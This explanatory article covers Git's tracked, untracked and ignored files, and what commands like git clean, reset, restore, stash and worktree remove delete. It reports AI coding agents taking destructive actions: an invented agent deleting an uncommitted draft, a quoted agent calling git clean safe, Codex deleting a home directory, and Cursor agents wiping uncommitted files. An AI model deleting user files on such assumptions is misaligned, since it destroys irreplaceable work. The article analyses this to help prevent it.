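# Why untracked and gitignored files are not safe for AI agents to delete

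## How git sorts files into tracked, untracked and ignored

Git is a version control system that most software projects use to save successive copies of their files, so that people can return to an earlier state or combine their work. It saves only the files that someone has told it to record, and a project folder usually holds others. AI coding agents, which do programming work on a user's computer, sometimes delete those other files because Git has no record of them.

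Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up a small survey analysis project before a colleague looks at it. The agent finds that the `notes/` subfolder is untracked and runs `git clean -fd`, which deletes untracked files and folders. `notes/` held the only draft of the survey report. The user had never committed it, so Git has no copy to restore.

That scene is invented, but a real agent has reasoned the same way. In *please tell code agents*, a message to the Git developers' mailing list, Mills (2026) quoted an agent that chose `git clean` because "The files are untracked" and called the command a "safe alternative to rm" (`rm` is the ordinary command for deleting a file). Mills did not tell the list what the agent had removed.

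### Repository, working tree, index and commit

A Git project's folder normally contains both a working tree and a repository. The working tree is the set of project files on disk that a person opens and edits. The repository stores the project's history, normally in a hidden subfolder called `.git`. Programmers also call the whole folder the "repository", or "repo", which is a little dangerous because a file can be "in the repo" in this sense even if the actual repository has no copy of it.

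A commit is a snapshot of the project at one point in its history. Git builds the snapshot from the index, also called the staging area, rather than directly from the working tree. Git's glossary defines the index as a stored version of the working tree. Running `git add analysis.py` copies the file's current content into the repository and writes an entry for it in the index. Running `git commit` then makes a snapshot of everything the index lists.

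Entries stay in Git's index after a commit and go into the next snapshot as well, because a commit stores the state of the whole project, not a list of changes. Jakub Narębski explained this on the mailing list in reply to Forrest (2011), *A Basic Git Question About File Tracking*. Forrest had assumed, as newcomers often do, that the index empties after each commit, and asked how Git could otherwise know which files to commit.

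Once someone commits content, the repository holds a copy that Git can restore if the file on disk disappears. Running `git add` also saves a copy to the repository, but only of the content at that moment, so later edits exist only on disk. A file that nobody has ever added exists only on disk too. Kansas State University's *Staging and Committing*, a textbook chapter for beginners, explains that students cannot restore an untracked file they delete, because the repository has no saved version.

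Copies on other machines do not help either. When a user pushes to a remote repository, such as one on GitHub, Git sends commits and their contents, so the uncommitted draft in `notes/` would have stayed on the user's laptop however often the user pushed.

### The three kinds of file

A tracked file is one that Git records because it is in the last commit or someone has added it to the index. An untracked file is one in the working tree that Git neither records nor has instructions to ignore. An ignored file is one that Git does not record because its path matches a pattern in a `.gitignore` file or a similar list. Untracked and ignored files are both outside version control.

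Usage is looser than these definitions. The Git developer Elijah Newren complained about this in *precious-files.txt* (Newren, 2023), a design document that proposes a new class of "precious" files, which Git would ignore but not treat as expendable. Newren noted that "untracked" strictly means neither tracked nor ignored, but that readers easily take it to mean "not tracked". Newren also noted that Git itself is inconsistent, since in the command `git ls-files --others` the word may cover both untracked and ignored files. The official manual's page on ignore files also opens by calling them lists of "intentionally untracked files", which treats ignored files as a kind of untracked file.

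Teaching materials sort files into different numbers of groups. Git's *Recording Changes to the Repository*, a chapter of *Pro Git*, sorts every file as tracked or untracked, so ignored files count as untracked. Safari Books Online's *File Classifications in Git* makes ignored files a third group. Kansas State University's chapter has five groups because it divides tracked files by how close they are to being committed. A user who asks an agent to "remove the untracked files" may therefore mean to include ignored files or to keep them, and an agent that wrongly includes them could delete a folder of data.

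There is also a small dispute about which files count as tracked. In the exchange with Forrest, Jonathan Nieder called the *Pro Git* wording a bug and insisted that untracked means only "not in the index". Scott Chacon, who wrote the book, agreed that this was technically more correct. The two definitions give different results after `git rm --cached`, which removes a file from the index but leaves it on disk. By Nieder's definition the file is immediately untracked, even though the last commit still contains it. The history keeps that old copy but not anything the user writes in the file afterwards.

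### A .gitignore file and how its patterns work

The survey project might have this `.gitignore`:

```
# keep these out of commits
build/
*.log
.env
data/
```

The first line is a comment. `build/` ends in a slash, so it matches only directories. Here it covers a folder of charts that the program draws. `*.log` matches any name that ends in `.log`. `.env` is a common name for a file of passwords and settings, and in this project it holds the login for the survey server. `data/` covers the unedited responses that the user downloaded and a table of corrections that the user typed by hand.

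None of these patterns has a slash at the beginning or in the middle, so each applies at every level below the `.gitignore` file, and even a folder called `data` three levels down matches. The user would have to write `/data/` to restrict the pattern to the top level. An exclamation mark reverses a pattern, but Git would still ignore the hand-made table if the user added `!data/corrections.csv`, because Git cannot re-include a file when a pattern excludes its parent directory.

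Git ignores files by matching their paths against patterns. It does not check how a file was created or whether another copy exists, so a pattern meant for one file can also match another. In one example from the manual page for ignore files, the pattern `vmlinux*` is meant for the compiled Linux kernel but also matches `vmlinux.lds.S`, which is source code, so a second `.gitignore` in a subdirectory has to make an exception for it. In another, a project ignores generated HTML pages but makes an exception for `foo.html`, which someone maintains by hand.

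A pattern has no effect on a file that is already tracked. If the user had committed `run.log` before writing the `.gitignore`, Git would keep tracking it. The patterns alone are therefore not enough to identify the ignored files. Some patterns may also be outside the project's `.gitignore`, because Git reads two other lists: `info/exclude`, which is inside the repository but isn't included in other people's copies of the project, and a personal list that applies to all of one user's projects.

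### What git status shows and what it leaves out

The *Pro Git* chapter calls `git status` the main tool for finding out which files are in which state. In its short format, the survey project before the clean-up looks like this:

```
$ git status --short
 M analysis.py
?? notes/
```

The `M` marks a tracked file with an uncommitted edit. The two question marks stand for untracked. Everything the `.gitignore` matches is missing from the list, since Git shows ignored files only on request:

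```
$ git status --short --ignored
 M analysis.py
?? notes/
!! .env
!! build/
!! data/
!! run.log
```

Two exclamation marks stand for ignored. Four more entries have appeared, among them the passwords and the data. Even now the list is coarse. Git's manual page for the command documents a default mode, "normal", in which an untracked directory takes up one line however much it contains, and ignored directories get the same treatment. `?? notes/` could be an empty text file in a folder or two hundred pages of interviews. To see individual files the user has to add a further option:

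```
$ git status --short --ignored --untracked-files=all
 M analysis.py
?? notes/draft.md
?? notes/interviews.md
!! .env
!! build/chart.png
!! data/corrections.csv
!! data/responses.csv
!! run.log
```

Only this last version lists `draft.md`, the file that the agent deleted in the opening scene, and `corrections.csv`. A person or agent who relies on plain `git status` may never learn that either file exists. Searching for untracked files takes time in a large project, so users can turn the search off with the `status.showUntrackedFiles` setting. Plain `git status` then lists only tracked files.

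Git's glossary calls a working tree clean when it corresponds to the current commit. This means that the tracked files match the history, but the folder can still contain other valuable files. If the user committed `analysis.py` and the notes, the ordinary long form of `git status` would report "nothing to commit, working tree clean", even though `.env` and `data/` would still be on disk with no copy in the repository.

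### The stated purpose of .gitignore

According to the Git manual, the purpose of ignore files is to "ensure that certain files not tracked by Git remain untracked", which in practice keeps them out of commits. Without the pattern for `.env`, a user who ran `git add .`, which adds everything in the current folder, would include the server password in the next commit. After a push, everyone with access to the project could read it. The *Pro Git* chapter adds that people also do not want `git status` to keep listing files they don't intend to add.

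The manual also says that a project's shared `.gitignore` normally lists files that the build generates, and that a user's personal list is for an editor's backup and temporary files. Software can regenerate most of these files. The manual describes `info/exclude` more broadly, as a place for auxiliary files specific to one person's workflow, which need not be computer-generated. *File Classifications in Git* lists personal notes alongside compiler output as commonly ignored files.

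All of this concerns what enters the history. The manual page on ignore files does not cover whether anyone may delete ignored files. However, Git's developers have traditionally treated them as expendable in some other Git commands, a practice Newren proposed to change.

### How a coding agent comes to run these commands

A coding agent is a program that connects a language model to tools on a computer. The user types a request in plain language, and the model outputs an action, such as opening a file, changing some lines or running a command. The program carries out the action and returns the result to the model as text. The model then chooses the next action, and the cycle repeats until it judges the task finished. Examples include Claude Code, Codex and Cursor.

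An agent runs commands through the shell, the program that executes typed instructions such as `rm` or `git clean`. The user generally starts the agent inside the project folder, and its commands act on the user's real working tree rather than a copy. Unless something restricts the agent, its commands have the same power over the files as the user's own. When OpenAI looked into reports of Codex deleting files in July 2026, the company's Thibault Sottiaux said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026) that the losses most commonly occurred in full access mode without a sandbox, a barrier that limits what a command can reach. The model had tried to set up a temporary directory and mistakenly deleted the user's home directory, where a person's own files are normally stored.

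Many agents ask before running a command, but many users turn this off because it slows the work. Prejsnar (2026), in *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*, reported to Cursor that an agent had wiped files, including policy files that had never been committed. A Cursor employee traced the loss to the Auto-Run setting, which lets the agent run terminal commands, including destructive Git commands, without approval. Several sub-agents had also been editing the same working tree at once, and the destructive commands were an attempt to recover from their conflicting edits.

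Git is hard to use well, and the programmer Simon Willison recommends agents for untangling merge conflicts, where two people have changed the same lines, and for finding lost code. He recommends them for lost code only if the user committed it at some point or put it aside with `git stash`, a command that stores unfinished work in the repository. An agent searching the repository can't find a draft that was never in it.

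The agent in the opening scene had one piece of evidence about `notes/`, a pair of question marks, which correctly showed that nobody had added the folder to the index. People may leave a file out of the index because it is rubbish, because the next build will replace it, or because they haven't got round to adding it. A Cursor user who had lost files took the opposite view to the agent's, writing in the forum request *Include `.gitignore`ed files in checkpoint* that "the most valuable data in many real projects is gitignored". If that is even sometimes true, an agent needs to know how much, if anything, it can infer from a file's status about whether the file may be deleted.

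## Why people keep irreplaceable files outside version control

An agent that deletes a file because Git has no record of it relies on a short argument:

1. The file is not in Git.
2. So nobody chose to keep it.
3. So it can go.

`git status` is reliable evidence for the first statement, but the second doesn't follow from it. Git records only whether someone put a file into the index or a commit, and people also keep files in other ways. In the survey project, the user chose to keep `notes/draft.md` by typing it and saving it to disk. The last step is also weaker than it looks, since being undecided about a file doesn't mean that a person has decided to throw it away.

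Even a well-run project will often have valuable files outside version control. Many programmers generally try to commit all the source code worth keeping, which is good practice, but good practice also forbids committing passwords and discourages committing very large files. The absence of a file from version control therefore doesn't show that it is safe to delete.

### Reasons for ignoring a file

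A `.gitignore` entry is an instruction not to commit, and it carries no reason unless somebody has written one in a comment. Six reasons are common:

| Reason | Example | Getting the file back |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | A chart that a script draws | Run the script again |
| Secret | The login for the survey server | Obtain a new login, if someone can still issue one |
| Machine-specific | Folder paths that fit one laptop | Set them up again by hand |
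| Too large | The unedited survey responses | Download them again, if the server still has them |
| Private | A user's notes to themselves | Write them again from memory |
| Unfinished | A chapter not ready for colleagues | Write it again |

Only the first reason suggests that the file can be rebuilt. A dataset too large for Git, for example, could be a public download or ten years of somebody's field measurements.

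A single `.gitignore` file often mixes these reasons without marking the difference. A widely copied one for Python projects lists `.env` and `.venv` next to each other under the heading "Environments". `.venv` normally holds downloaded libraries, which a command or two can reinstall, but those commands can't recover the passwords in `.env`.

Often nobody has considered whether a particular file should be ignored. Hora, Montandon and Costa (2026), in *What's Inside a GitHub Repository?*, found a `.gitignore` in 95% of 10,000 actively maintained projects, and suggested that it is common partly because GitHub offers to generate one when a user creates a repository. The patterns in a generated `.gitignore` predate the files they match, so they can't reflect a judgement of those files' worth. Other programs, including some of the tools described below, add entries while they run.

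### Drafts that nobody has added yet

Every tracked file was untracked until someone ran `git add`. Untracked files therefore include the newest work in a project, which is often the work its author cares about most at the time.

Some people add a file to version control within minutes of creating it, while others wait until the text is fit for colleagues to read. A file that has been untracked for a month may therefore be rubbish or a month's work on a report.

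If an agent creates a test script and a temporary results file while it works, `git status` shows both with two question marks, just as it shows the user's draft. If the user then asks the agent to clean up after itself, the agent can't tell from this list which files it created.

Newren's design document for Git describes untracked files as "Not considered expendable", in contrast to ignored files, so an agent that deletes files because they are marked as untracked is going further than Git's developers intend. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) advises users to plan recovery for their whole workflow, since restoring the source code alone may not get them working again.

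### Passwords and keys

Programs often need a secret, such as a password or an API key (a long string that identifies a paying customer to an online service). OpenAI advises its customers to keep API keys in environment variables, which are named settings that a program reads from the operating system, so they can commit and share their code without exposing the keys. Developers usually store a project's settings of this kind in a `.env` file.

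Some secrets are harder to replace than others. OpenAI displays a full secret key only once, when the customer creates it. Someone who loses the key has to create a new one and update the application to use it. That may take ten minutes for one key on one laptop. It takes longer if the lost `.env` file held keys for several services, or if the person who can create new ones has left the company. The file may also contain settings that nobody wrote down anywhere else.

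Rails, a framework for building web applications, encrypts an application's passwords into `config/credentials.yml.enc`, which developers can safely commit. The decryption key is in `config/master.key`, which Rails automatically adds to `.gitignore`. The Rails instructions include both "Don't commit the key!" and "Don't lose this master key!", and warn that nobody can read the encrypted credentials without it. If an agent deleted the only copy of `master.key`, the loss of those credentials could be permanent, even though Git would still have the encrypted file.

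Rails recommends storing the key in a password manager that the team can access. Rails can also read the key from an environment variable, so a running server may have another copy. A team that has done either loses very little when the file disappears. But an agent can't tell this from `config/master.key` itself, which looks the same on disk whether or not another copy exists. Security guidance also tends to keep the number of copies small. An engineering guide by 18F, a former technology office of the US government, tells developers to store the Rails key securely and share it only with the people and systems that need it.

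Git's developers know about this conflict. In a reply about Newren's proposal, Thiel (2024) named `.env` as a file that must never be tracked and sketched a way to mark it as a file to keep.

### Datasets that a tool has ignored on purpose

Git handles very large files badly, so people who work with data often use a second tool beside it. DVC, short for Data Version Control, is one of these. According to DVC's *add*, the manual page for the command, `dvc add` is meant for datasets and other files "too big for Git to handle directly". It works as follows when a user runs `dvc add data.csv`:

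- DVC stores the content in a cache, by default the folder `.dvc/cache` inside the project.
- It writes a small text file, `data.csv.dvc`, which contains a hash of the data, a short code calculated from the content. The user commits this file to Git.
- It adds `/data.csv` to `.gitignore`, so that nobody commits the data itself.

The argument's second statement is false here. `data.csv` is in `.gitignore` because someone chose to keep it and record its versions.

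If an agent deletes only `data.csv`, DVC can restore it from the cache. But DVC's *Internal Directories and Files* explains that Git also ignores the cache, and that the data files in the working tree may be only links to the cached files. A command that removes every ignored file therefore removes both the dataset and its local backup. The user can then recover the data only if they had sent it to remote storage with `dvc push` or have another copy. Git would still have `data.csv.dvc`, but the hash in that file can only be used to verify a recovered copy, not to rebuild the data.

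The cache is also easy to mistake for rubbish. "Cache" usually means copies that a program can fetch or calculate again. Files in DVC's cache have names like `37cde4893c59f76f005a8123d8e8e6`, which give no sign that they might be interview transcripts or photographs. Bulk deletion of ignored files would also remove `.dvc/config.local`, where users may keep the credentials for remote storage. Even if a remote copy existed, a user who kept them there would have to find the login before downloading it.

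A file can also go from ignored to untracked without any change to its content. In an example from DVC's *How to Stop Tracking Data*, the user stops tracking `data.csv` with `dvc remove data.csv.dvc`. DVC deletes the file's `.gitignore` entry, and `git status` then lists `data.csv` as untracked. If the user then clears the cached copy with `dvc gc -w`, as the page suggests, the untracked file may be the only copy left.

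Smaller tools also keep irreplaceable data outside version control. Workflow Canvas records data analysis runs in a database that shows which method and settings produced each result. The tool's *Project Anatomy* explains that the setup command lists this database in `.gitignore` because it is "state rather than source", and that users must back it up to keep their results recoverable.

### Editor state and shelved changes

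IntelliJ IDEA, a code editor made by JetBrains, keeps each project's settings in a folder called `.idea`. When the user turns on version control, IntelliJ adds `workspace.xml`, the file of personal settings, to `.gitignore` to avoid conflicts with colleagues' settings, according to JetBrains' *Project settings*.

The same page lists files and folders that users should not put under version control. They include the `out` folder, which holds compiled programs that IntelliJ can produce again, but also `.idea/dictionaries`, which holds words the user has added to the spelling checker, and `.idea/shelf`, which can contain unfinished work.

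Shelving sets edits aside for later. Suppose a programmer has half rewritten `analysis.py` and then has to fix something urgent. IntelliJ can save the edits as a patch, a file that describes the changed lines, and return `analysis.py` to its committed version. Until the programmer reapplies the patch, `git status` can report a clean working tree even though the only copy of the new work is in an ignored folder.

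JetBrains' *Shelve or stash changes* confirms that the shelf is under the project directory by default, and the `.gitignore` that IntelliJ creates inside `.idea` lists it. JetBrains suggests moving the shelf elsewhere to avoid deleting it accidentally when cleaning the working copy. In the JetBrains support thread *Lost Shelf*, a user called the location "a dangerous default" because `git clean -xdf`, which deletes untracked and ignored files, would remove it. Dmitriy Smirnov replied that the previous location was dangerous too, because developers had lost work when they cleared the IDE's configuration or moved to a new version.

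Smirnov also pointed out that IntelliJ's Local History, a separate record of recent edits, can restore deleted shelves. However, one user in another support thread, *How Do I Move Shelf Back To The Profile?*, found the lost changes in Local History but had no easy way to gather them into one set.

Losing `workspace.xml` is less serious. A user commenting on JetBrains' *How to manage projects under Version Control Systems* noted that WebStorm, a related editor, uses the file to store the configurations for starting, building and testing a project. No build script will regenerate these. Someone can usually recreate them by hand, but it may take an afternoon.

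### How often the guess is right

An ignored file picked at random can probably be rebuilt, because most ignored files are likely to be downloaded libraries and build output. A web project might have 30,000 library files in an ignored folder and one `.env`. An agent that assumed all of these files were disposable would be wrong only about the `.env`.

No study seems to measure what proportion of ignored files are precious. Newren's document offers only a judgement, by people who know Git well, that the expendable ones will be a "much larger class". Hora and colleagues counted how many projects have a `.gitignore` (the share rose from 84.5% in 2016 to 95% in 2026) but did not analyse the patterns inside. Their sample was public projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark), which may differ from a private folder of survey data. A study of the patterns would still not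 cover the files themselves, because ignored files normally never reach GitHub. Researchers would have to look at people's own disks and ask which files they could replace.

The share of ignored items that are hard to replace also depends on whether you count files or entries in Git's output. `git status --ignored` normally lists a folder of 30,000 library files as one entry and `.env` as another. If only `.env` is hard to replace, that is one file in 30,001 but one of the two entries. An agent that assumes almost everything on this list is disposable, because ignored files nearly always are, is applying a rate for files to a list of entries.

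### The risk of deleting forty entries at once

Cleaning commands usually act on many files together, and a small risk for each adds up. Suppose a project has 40 ignored entries and each has a 2% chance of containing something irreplaceable. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. If the chances are independent, the probability that all 40 are safe to delete is 0.98 multiplied by itself 40 times:

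0.98^40 ≈ 0.446

The probability of destroying at least one irreplaceable file is then 1 − 0.446, or about 55%. An agent that is right 98% of the time about each entry would do serious damage in more than half of such clean-ups. Other assumptions give these results:

| Chance that one entry is irreplaceable | Deleting 10 entries | Deleting 40 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 18% |
| 2% | 18% | 55% |
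| 5% | 40% | 87% |

In practice, the chances are unlikely to be independent. A small software library may have nothing valuable among its ignored files, while a research project may have several valuable ones. Suppose that in four projects out of five no entry is irreplaceable, and in the fifth each entry has a 10% chance of being irreplaceable. The average is still 2% per entry, but the probability of a loss, averaged across all the projects, falls from 55% to about 20%, and in the fifth project it is over 98%. So 55% may well be too high as an average, though it would be far too low for people whose projects contain irreplaceable files. An agent can often tell which sort of project it is in by looking at the other files.

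The size of a loss matters as much as its probability. If the agent deletes a build folder that someone still wanted, the user waits perhaps ten minutes for a rebuild, but hand-written work may take 20 hours to write again, if the user can do it at all. A 2% chance of losing 20 hours is an expected loss of 24 minutes per entry, or 16 hours for 40 entries, while asking the user about the whole list might take two minutes.

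Being cautious about deletion has drawbacks. Old build output can take up many gigabytes, and leftover compiled files sometimes cause confusing errors that only a fresh build will fix. Users also get tired of questions. These problems are a good reason to ask one question about a list of files rather than 40 separate ones, but they don't justify deleting files without looking at them.

The designers of at least one agent reached a similar conclusion. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reproduces an instruction that lets the agent freely take local, reversible actions but requires it to ask before deleting files. The stated reason is that pausing does little harm, while losing work can do a lot. The word "reversible" matters because deleting an untracked draft is entirely local, but Git cannot undo it.

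### Better evidence about whether a file is disposable

An agent can usually find better evidence of whether a file can be regenerated than Git's `??` or `!!` status codes. It can look for a script that produces the file. If `analysis.py` writes `build/chart.png`, the chart can probably be regenerated. A stronger test is to move the `build` folder aside, run the script and see whether it recreates the chart.

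`analysis.py` draws the chart from the tables in `data/`, so the user can rebuild `build/` only while `data/` exists. The user can download the responses in `data/` again only with the login in `.env`. Deleting `build/`, `data/` or `.env` might look safe to an agent that considered each one alone, but deleting all three could leave the user unable to recreate any of them. An agent therefore has to check all the files it means to remove together.

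A file that a program wrote may still contain a person's decisions. One example from the discussion of Newren's proposal was `.config`, the settings file for building the Linux kernel. A menu program typically writes it, but a person has chosen the options. In a comment on the guidance about sharing projects, JetBrains staff said that users can safely leave a file out of version control if the IDE generates it on import and it has no manual customizations. Meeting both conditions is also a reasonable minimum for deleting a file. Another commenter pointed out that some project files that IntelliJ generates also contain settings that the import would not restore.

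Modification dates help to show whether someone has edited a file by hand. Files from one build usually have modification times within seconds or minutes of each other. `corrections.csv` might have changed on six different days, which suggests that a person edited it. Dates can mislead, because copying a project or unpacking an archive can reset them for every file. The first few lines of a file may settle the question, since many generators put a "do not edit" notice there.

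Deleting a file is much less serious if there is another copy that the same command won't remove. When an agent clears all ignored files, it deletes DVC's cache too, but a copy in remote storage survives. The agent should also check that the copy is current, since a backup doesn't include changes made after it was taken.

It also helps to know who created the file, which an agent can check in its own log. The operating system's ownership record doesn't help, because an agent normally runs under the user's account and its files have the same owner as the user's. If the log shows that the agent created `tmp_test.py` an hour ago and nobody has changed the file since, the agent has a fair case for deleting it. But a report that the user asked the agent to write would pass the same check, so the agent also has to consider what the file was for.

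For the survey project, the evidence might look like this:

| Entry | Evidence | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| `build/` | `analysis.py` writes everything in it | Can be rebuilt while `data/` exists |
| `run.log` | A program adds a line at each run | Cannot be recreated, but probably unwanted |
| `data/responses.csv` | Matches a file on the survey server | Can be replaced while the server and login work |
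| `data/corrections.csv` | No script writes it, and it changed on six days | Treat as an original |
| `.env` | No script writes it, and the name suggests passwords | Ask the user |
| `notes/` | The files are older than the agent's session | Treat as an original |

`git status` puts `build/` and `data/` in the same category, although only `data/` contains hand-made work. An agent could find most of the evidence in this table with a few searches and directory listings, but it would have to ask the user whether they have the server password in a password manager or a printed copy of the draft at home.

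## What each git command does to files outside version control

The Git commands an agent might use to tidy a folder destroy different things. `git clean -fd`, the command in the opening scene, deletes untracked files but leaves ignored ones. Other commands delete ignored files but leave untracked ones, or leave both and discard edits to tracked files. Git's manual pages describe most of this behaviour, and anyone with Git can check it in a few minutes on a folder of worthless files.

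### A scratch repository

These commands build such a folder:

```
git init scratch
cd scratch
printf '.env\ndata/\n' > .gitignore
echo 'first version' > notes.md
git add .gitignore notes.md
git commit -m 'start'

echo 'an afternoon of edits' >> notes.md
echo 'new chapter' > draft.md
git add draft.md
echo 'loose thoughts' > ideas.txt
echo 'PASSWORD=abc' > .env
mkdir data
echo '4,7,9' > data/survey.csv
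```

The result has one example of each status that matters here:

```
$ git status --short --ignored
A  draft.md
 M notes.md
?? ideas.txt
!! .env
!! data/
```

The `A` marks a file that is in the index but not in any commit. The last commit contains `notes.md` but not the afternoon of edits to it.

The table shows the effect of eight commands, each run on a fresh copy of the folder. `git worktree remove` works only on an extra working folder, so the last row assumes that the same files are in one.

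| Command | Usual purpose | Edit to `notes.md` | `draft.md` | `ideas.txt` | `.env` and `data/` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `git clean -fd` | Delete untracked files | Kept | Kept | Deleted | Kept |
| `git clean -fdx` | Delete untracked and ignored files | Kept | Kept | Deleted | Deleted |
| `git clean -fdX` | Delete ignored files only | Kept | Kept | Kept | Deleted |
| `git reset --hard` | Go back to the last commit | Lost | Deleted | Kept | Kept |
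| `git checkout -- .` | Discard edits | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| `git stash -u` | Set work aside | Moved to stash | Moved to stash | Moved to stash | Kept |
| `git stash -a` | Set everything aside | Moved to stash | Moved to stash | Moved to stash | Moved to stash |
| `git worktree remove` | Delete an extra working folder | Blocks removal | Blocks removal | Blocks removal | Deleted if nothing else blocks removal |

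### git clean

`git clean` deletes files outside version control, and its options determine which ones. With only `-f`, it deletes untracked files but does not go into untracked directories, "to avoid removing too much", according to Git's manual page. In the opening scene, `git clean -fd` removed `notes/` because of the `d`, and plain `git clean -f` would have left the folder in place. If the command is given a folder, as in `git clean -f notes/`, it deletes the folder's contents with or without `-d`.

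The `-x` option makes `git clean` delete ignored files as well as other untracked files, while `-X` makes it delete only ignored files. The manual recommends `-X` for rebuilding everything from scratch while keeping "manually created files", but it also deletes any ignored files that someone created by hand. In the scratch repository, `git clean -fdX` deletes the password and the survey data but keeps `ideas.txt`.

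The `-e` option of `git clean` adds a pattern to the ignore rules for one run, and whether this protects a file or deletes it depends on the case of the `x` option. With lowercase `-x`, `git clean -fdx -e .env` deletes the other untracked files and leaves `.env`. In the discussion of Newren's proposal, Thiel mentioned hearing of projects that keep such exclusions in their build scripts to protect particular files. But with capital `-X`, which deletes only ignored files, `git clean -fdX -e ideas.txt` deletes `ideas.txt` because the extra pattern makes it an ignored file.

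### git reset --hard

`git reset --hard` returns tracked files to their state in a commit, by default the latest one on the current branch (a branch is one line of commits, and a repository can have many). It does not delete every untracked file, though people commonly believe it does. In the scratch repository, `ideas.txt`, `.env` and `data/` are still on disk afterwards, but the edit to `notes.md` and all of `draft.md` are gone.

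`git reset --hard` deletes `draft.md` because the user's `git add` made the file tracked, and according to Git's manual page the command removes tracked files that the target commit lacks. So although `git add` saves a copy of the content in the repository, it also allows `git reset --hard` to delete the file from disk. The reset would have left `draft.md` alone if the user had never added it.

The command deletes an untracked file that is in the way of a tracked one. The current manual says only that it "may overwrite untracked files", which is vague enough to encourage the common belief. An older version of the manual page said more clearly that untracked files or directories in the way of writing tracked files "are simply deleted".

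Resetting to another commit can also delete a whole untracked directory. Git's *t2500 untracked overwriting*, one of the developers' automated tests, creates an untracked directory called `foo.t` with a file in it containing the word "precious". It then resets to a commit in which `foo.t` is an ordinary file. The test passes only if the reset replaces the directory with that file, so this is known behaviour rather than an accident.

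A plain `git reset --hard` can also overwrite an untracked file, even without moving to another commit. After `git rm --cached notes.md`, the file is untracked but the last commit still contains it. The next `git reset --hard` replaces the file with the committed version, erasing whatever the user has typed there since.

Other modes of `git reset` are less destructive. The default mode changes only the index, not the files on disk. `--keep` moves to another commit but stops if that would overwrite a local edit.

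### git checkout and git restore

`git checkout -- .` overwrites each tracked file on disk with the version in the index. This discards the edit to `notes.md`, because the user never staged it. `draft.md` stays, but any changes made to it since `git add` would be lost. The command does not change `ideas.txt`, `.env` or `data/`, because they aren't in the index.

The same command also switches branches. `git checkout some-branch` stops if the switch would overwrite an uncommitted edit, but `git checkout notes.md` discards the edit without a confirmation prompt. The commands look the same except that the last word names a branch in one and a file in the other, and Git guesses which is meant. The two dashes in `git checkout -- notes.md` mark what follows as a file name.

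Git's developers later divided these jobs between two new commands, `git switch` for branches and `git restore` for files. GitHub's *Highlights from Git 2.23* (2019) introduced them as experimental alternatives with a clearer separation. `git restore .` has the same effect on the scratch repository as `git checkout -- .`. A longer form is harsher than its older equivalent:

```
git restore --source=HEAD --staged --worktree .
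git checkout HEAD -- .
```

`HEAD` means the current commit. Both lines put `notes.md` back to its committed version, but the first also deletes `draft.md`. By default, `git restore` removes tracked files that the source lacks. According to its manual page, `git checkout` in its default mode never removes files when restoring this way. An agent that replaces `git checkout` with `git restore`, expecting the same result, can delete a new chapter.

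### git stash

`git stash` saves unfinished work and removes it from the working tree. Without options, it covers only tracked files. In the scratch repository, it stashes the edit to `notes.md` and the new `draft.md`, and leaves the other files where they are. With `-u` it also stashes `ideas.txt`, and with `-a` it also stashes `ideas.txt`, `.env` and `data/`.

According to Git's manual page, `git stash -a` stashes the ignored and untracked files and then removes them with `git clean`. The folder looks as empty as it would after `git clean -fdx`, but the files can be restored from the stash. *Stashing and Cleaning*, a chapter of *Pro Git*, recommends `git stash --all` (the long form of `-a`) as a safer option than cleaning for this reason. An agent can also make a backup by running `git stash -a` and then `git stash apply`, which puts the files back and keeps the saved copy.

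Stashing is an awkward way to back up some ignored files. A 40-gigabyte dataset would take a long time to copy and use a lot of disk space. Stashing `.env` would also put its password into the repository's storage. An ordinary push doesn't send stashes, but anyone who copies the whole project folder gets them. Programs that need `.env` will also fail until it is restored.

### git worktree remove

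`git worktree add ../second` creates a linked working tree in a folder called `second` beside the original, so a person or an agent can work on another branch without disturbing the original files. The new folder starts with only committed files. Someone who needs `.env` there has to copy it in, and any data a program produces there is new.

`git worktree remove ../second` deletes that folder. Git's manual page allows this only for a clean worktree, which it defines as one with no untracked files and no modified tracked files. Ignored files don't block the command, so they are deleted with the folder. In the message introducing the command, Git's *worktree remove*, the developers wrote, "Ignored files are not precious." Szeder (2019), in *worktree remove*, a later change to the command's error message, explains that the command refuses to delete a worktree with edits or untracked files in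 order to avoid data loss.

A reader can try it from the scratch repository:

```
git worktree add ../second
cp .env ../second/
git worktree remove ../second
```

Git deletes the folder without any message about `.env`. Little is lost here, since the original is still in `scratch`. The loss would be greater if `second/data/` held the output of a two-day simulation.

`git worktree remove` can also miss untracked files, because its check relies on the output of `git status`, which depends on the user's settings. A comment in the command's source code says this "may be a bad" assumption. If the user has set `status.showUntrackedFiles` to `no`, a folder containing an uncommitted `ideas.txt` looks clean, and Git will remove the folder along with the file.

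### Switching branches reverses the order

In `git clean -fd`, the ignored files are the safe ones. Switching branches treats them the other way round. To see this, build the scratch repository again, but run these lines immediately after the first commit:

```
git switch -c has-ideas
echo 'a colleague wrote this' > ideas.txt
git add ideas.txt
git commit -m 'add ideas'
git switch -

git switch -c has-env
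echo 'PASSWORD=old' > .env
git add -f .env
git commit -m 'add settings'
git switch -
```

They create two branches, one in which a colleague has committed an `ideas.txt` and one in which somebody has committed an `.env`. (`git switch -` returns to the previous branch.) After creating the remaining files as before, try to move to the first branch:

```
$ git switch has-ideas
error: The following untracked working tree files would be overwritten by checkout:
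	ideas.txt
Please move or remove them before you switch branches.
Aborting
```

Git refuses to overwrite the user's `ideas.txt`, but `git switch has-env` succeeds without a warning and replaces the contents of `.env` with `PASSWORD=old`. Going back with `git switch -` removes `.env` altogether, because the file is tracked on the branch the user is leaving and doesn't exist on the one they are returning to. Git never stored a copy of the user's password, so the repository has only the colleague's.

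Git's manual page for `git checkout` describes the default behavior as "Silently overwrite ignored files when switching branches". The option `--no-overwrite-ignore` makes the command stop instead. Git's *t2021 checkout overwrite* tests that the switch fails when it would remove an untracked file and succeeds when only ignored files are in the way.

This can happen in an ordinary repository. A colleague may commit an `.env` by mistake, or an old branch may date from before the team ignored the file. Merging also overwrites ignored files, so `git pull` can overwrite them when it merges other people's commits into the user's branch. `git merge` also has a `--no-overwrite-ignore` option, but Newren called it "virtually worthless" because it works only when Git can move the branch forward without creating a merge commit.

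These rules can be set side by side:

| Operation | Untracked `ideas.txt` | Ignored `.env` |
|---|---|---|
| `git clean -fd` | Deleted | Kept |
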